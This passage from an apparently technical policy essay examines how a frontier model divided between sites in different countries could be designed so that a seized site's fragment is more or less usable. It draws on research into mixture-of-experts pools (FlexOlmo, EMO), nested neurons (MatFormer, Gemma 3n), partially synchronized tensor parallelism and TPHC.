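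The state might also recover some of the owner's private text. With the maths expert included, the model completed 0.7 percent of sampled maths documents almost word for word from their first 32 tokens, compared with 0.1 percent for the public model, which had not seen them.

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) extends this approach to the later stages of training. Its method starts from a finished model, and each new expert can go through its own specialised training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Developers can then replace one expert without retraining the others. Such an expert would be more useful to a state than one trained only on raw text, because it could already carry out its tasks.

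### Experts that form groups by subject

FlexOlmo's developers decide in advance which expert learns what. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, let the groups form during training instead. Their model has 14 billion weights, with 127 routed experts and one shared expert per layer. In ordinary training, each token can use any routed expert. In EMO, all the tokens of one document must choose from the same pool:

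1. The router scores every expert for every token in the document.
2. The system averages the scores over the document and keeps the *d* experts with the highest averages as the pool.
3. Each token then uses the highest-scoring experts within the pool.

The pool size *d* is drawn at random for each document, from 8 to all 127, so that the model learns to work with pools of any size. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that often share a pool come to specialise in the same subjects. Wang and colleagues found groups of experts for health, US politics, and film and music reviews. In an ordinary model trained on the same data, the groups reflected features such as prepositions and proper names, which occur in texts on every subject. This helps explain why a subset of an ordinary model's experts fails on all subjects.

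The next table gives EMO's MMLU scores in percent, where guessing gives about 25. The middle column is for a model trained with document pools for all of its 1 trillion tokens. The last column is for an ordinary model trained with them only for a final 50 billion tokens.

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout | Pools only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
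| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

EMO loses about one point when it runs with only a quarter of its experts, and about three with only an eighth. An ordinary model of the same design loses about 10 and 15 points in the same two cases. The last column suggests that a developer could make an existing model partly separable with about 5 percent more training. A state with only a fragment of the model couldn't do this, because it wouldn't have the other experts.

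Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into 16 subject areas and chose a different set of experts for each, so the 41.4 percent score is an average over 16 sets of 32 experts. A seized site would have just one set. When they chose experts at random, scores fell quickly toward the level of guessing as the sets got smaller. Even well-chosen small sets did worse on miscellaneous questions than small models trained from scratch.

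So a site's share of EMO could be nearly useless or nearly complete for one subject, depending on how the operator placed the experts. EMO is also small and solves only 12 percent of GSM8K problems with all its experts, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a subset of a frontier model could write long solutions.

### Nested neurons

*MatFormer* (2023) introduced nested training, which produces an equivalent of tensor slices. It trains a model to work with only the first eighth, quarter or half of the neurons in each feed-forward network, as well as with all of them. Each training step picks one of these four sizes at random and updates only the neurons in use. The first eighth is therefore updated in every step, while the second half is updated in only one step in four, and always together with the first half.

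The largest language model in the study has 850 million weights. The table compares its nested versions with models of the same sizes that the researchers trained separately. The perplexities are calculated from the published losses.

| Neurons used per layer | Weights in use (millions) | Perplexity: nested | Perplexity: separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 850 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| Inner half | 696 | 17.9 | 18.4 |
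| Inner quarter | 620 | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Inner eighth | 582 | 19.8 | 20.4 |

Removing the outer half of the neurons raises perplexity by only 4 percent without retraining. By contrast, when Mugnaini and colleagues removed a similar share of LLaMA-2 7B's neurons, the model lost about 12 points on multiple-choice tests, even after fine-tuning.

Google used the method in Gemma 3n, an open model for phones and laptops. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that the larger version, E4B, contains the smaller one, E2B, and that Google trained both at the same time. Feed-forward layers are 16,384 neurons wide in E4B and can be cut to 8,192. Google also released E2B as a separate download, and Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* confirms that E2B can answer requests without the rest of E4B's weights.

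If two sites divided such a model's neurons in numerical order, one would get the inner half and the other the outer half. The two halves would have the same number of weights, but the inner half would be much more useful. *MatFormer* does not test the outer half alone. The outer half would probably do worse than a random half of an ordinary model, because it is never trained to work without the inner neurons, and training tends to put the most important functions in the inner neurons. Any neurons needed for attention sinks would probably also be among the inner ones, since even the smallest nested version has to work on its own.

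The table's results are for models with all their attention heads, so a site with the inner neurons but only half the heads would not have one of these trained models. In a separate experiment, *MatFormer* nested the heads in the same way, with versions that used a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of them. A developer who nested both the neurons and the heads might create a tensor slice that worked well alone.

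The full nested model performs about as well as an ordinary one, but training it took about 2.6 times as much computation because it was trained at four sizes. That is worthwhile for a company that wants all four models, but it is a lot of extra computation for one that wants only the largest. A frontier developer would therefore probably nest a model only if it planned to use the smaller versions.

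### Tensor parallelism with fewer sums

Nested training lets one part of a model run on its own. Reducing communication between devices during training could make every part less dependent on the others, because each would be trained to work with less data from other devices. Sync-Point Drop reduces communication only after training, by skipping sums across devices.

*Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* divides the residual stream into a shared and a private portion. If the stream has *h* numbers and the developer chooses a fraction *p*, the devices add up their results only for the first *ph* numbers. For the rest, each device keeps its own result and passes it to its own part of the next layer. Setting *p* = 1 gives ordinary tensor parallelism, and lowering it to 0.5 halves the data the devices exchange.

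The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, using *p* = 0.5 and dividing each layer across eight devices. On Wikipedia text, the larger model had a perplexity of 13.41, compared with 13.51 for an ordinary model, and the smaller had a perplexity of 19.80, compared with 19.59. Most differences on the other tests were within the margin of error.

They also trained a model with 130 million weights at several values of *p*. Its validation loss (lower is better) was 2.03 with full sums, 2.02 with half, 2.03 with three tenths and 2.07 with one tenth. In further runs with different numbers of devices, the loss rose clearly only at small values of *p*. When more devices shared the model, the rise was larger and began at a higher *p*. With eight devices, the loss was lowest at a *p* of 0.6, so a little independence helped.

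The study does not test one device's share of the model on its own, and it leaves running a trained model on a different number of devices to future work. The design suggests that a lone share would work better than one from an ordinary model. The private portion of the stream normally holds only the device's own contributions, so nothing would be missing there at first. The shared portion would lack everything the other devices normally add, and the resulting errors would spread to both portions in the next layer. This could still ruin the output at *p* = 0.5. Much less would be missing at *p* = 0.1, although the device would still have only its own heads and neurons.

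*TPHC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the devices' results separate, but its method probably makes the devices more dependent on one another. The model has several residual streams, for example four, instead of one. In earlier models of this type, the devices add up their partial outputs as usual, and each layer writes the sum to all the streams. In TPHC, each device reads its own mixture of the streams, and its output stays separate until the model writes a different mixture of all the outputs to each stream.

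This improves the model without adding weights to attention or the feed-forward networks. In models with 1.1 billion weights, training loss was 2.117 for an ordinary transformer, 2.097 for the earlier design with four streams, and 2.082 for TPHC. But the devices have to send more data. When four devices each keep a copy of all the streams, each sends twice as many numbers as in the earlier design.

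The main experiments always use all the devices, so they do not show what one device could do alone. Each device's input is a mixture of streams that the other devices have also written to, and the model calculates the mixing proportions from all the streams. A device running alone would therefore lack the other devices' outputs, and its mixing proportions would be wrong. The four streams end up pointing in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.917, partly because they contain outputs from several devices. Their similarity therefore does not show that one device could replace the others.

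### The trade-off between robustness and custody

With two sites, no design can both survive the loss of either site and prevent a state from using the one it seizes. If site A can run the model when site B fails, it can also run the model after a government seizes site A and cuts the link. With three or more sites, the two goals can be partly compatible. In principle, a developer could train a model to work with any two of three sites but not with one, much as Shamir's secret-sharing scheme requires a minimum number of shares.

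One way to train a model to tolerate missing parts would be to switch off parts at random, as dropout does. A test of traffic compression on the 130-million-weight model gives a rough idea of how much this might raise the loss. During training, the researchers randomly deleted some of the numbers that devices send to each other in the forward pass. Deleting a tenth raised the loss from 2.03 to 2.06, and deleting half raised it to 2.30, whereas keeping half of the stream private had not raised it. A missing site removes the same heads and neurons every time, so training a model to tolerate that could affect the loss quite differently.

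Reducing traffic between sites also tends to make the fragments more useful. At *p* = 0.1, the traffic between two sites in a training step on 4 million tokens would fall from 14 TB each way to 1.4 TB, if the method works at that scale, and each site would hold a more independent slice of the model. With EMO's document pools, an operator could put all the experts for one subject at the same site. Most tokens would then not need to cross the border for their experts, and each site would hold a nearly complete set of experts for certain subjects. Partners who split a model between countries have more reason to want these savings than a company with a single data centre.

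Wang and colleagues suggest that operators could switch off the groups of experts that handle sensitive subjects such as biomedicine. Partners could go further and keep those experts out of a country they trusted less. But the country that held them might have the whole capability for that subject, because a small group of experts is enough.

Partners can remove some of these risks without retraining by choosing which parts of the model each site holds. They could give one site a nested model's odd-numbered neurons and the other its even-numbered ones, so that neither had a complete inner model. The order in which the neurons' outputs are added doesn't affect the sum, so this split wouldn't affect the full model when all the sites are connected. Partners could also divide each of EMO's subject groups between the sites, but they would lose the savings in traffic.

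FlexOlmo doesn't offer this remedy, because every site that trains an expert needs a copy of the public part. It suits partners who want to protect their data and be able to leave, but not those who want the model to run only with everyone's agreement.

### Making the parts depend on one another

Ordinary training makes experts depend on one another. Developers add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, and they often calculate it over a few documents at a time. Wang and colleagues wanted the tokens of each document to use only a few experts, but found that this penalty pushes them towards many. They had to calculate it over many more documents to make EMO's training stable.

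This dependence doesn't seem to make the full model worse. The ordinary model that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison scored 0.8 to 1.9 points higher than EMO on four of five sets of tests, and slightly lower on MMLU. The TPHC results suggest that dependence can even improve a model, though it requires more communication. In an 8-billion-weight model with four streams divided among four devices, training took 9 percent longer with TPHC than with the earlier design.

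Partners could also add dependence to a finished model, because contributions from different sites can cancel. Suppose both sites add a neuron with the same incoming weights *a*, but one gives it outgoing weights *b* and the other −*b*. The full model computes

f(x·a) b + f(x·a) (−b) = 0,

so its output doesn't change. A site running alone would add f(x·a) b to its residual stream with nothing to cancel it. If *b* is large, a few such neurons in every layer could make the fragment useless, while adding very little computation to the full model.

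The added neurons would slow a state down but not stop it. Using only ordinary text, the state could delete neurons one group at a time and keep every deletion that improved the fragment's predictions. Large values of *b* would make the added neurons easier to find and increase rounding errors in the full model. Even if the state found and deleted them all, it would have only the original fragment, which is missing half of the heads and neurons.
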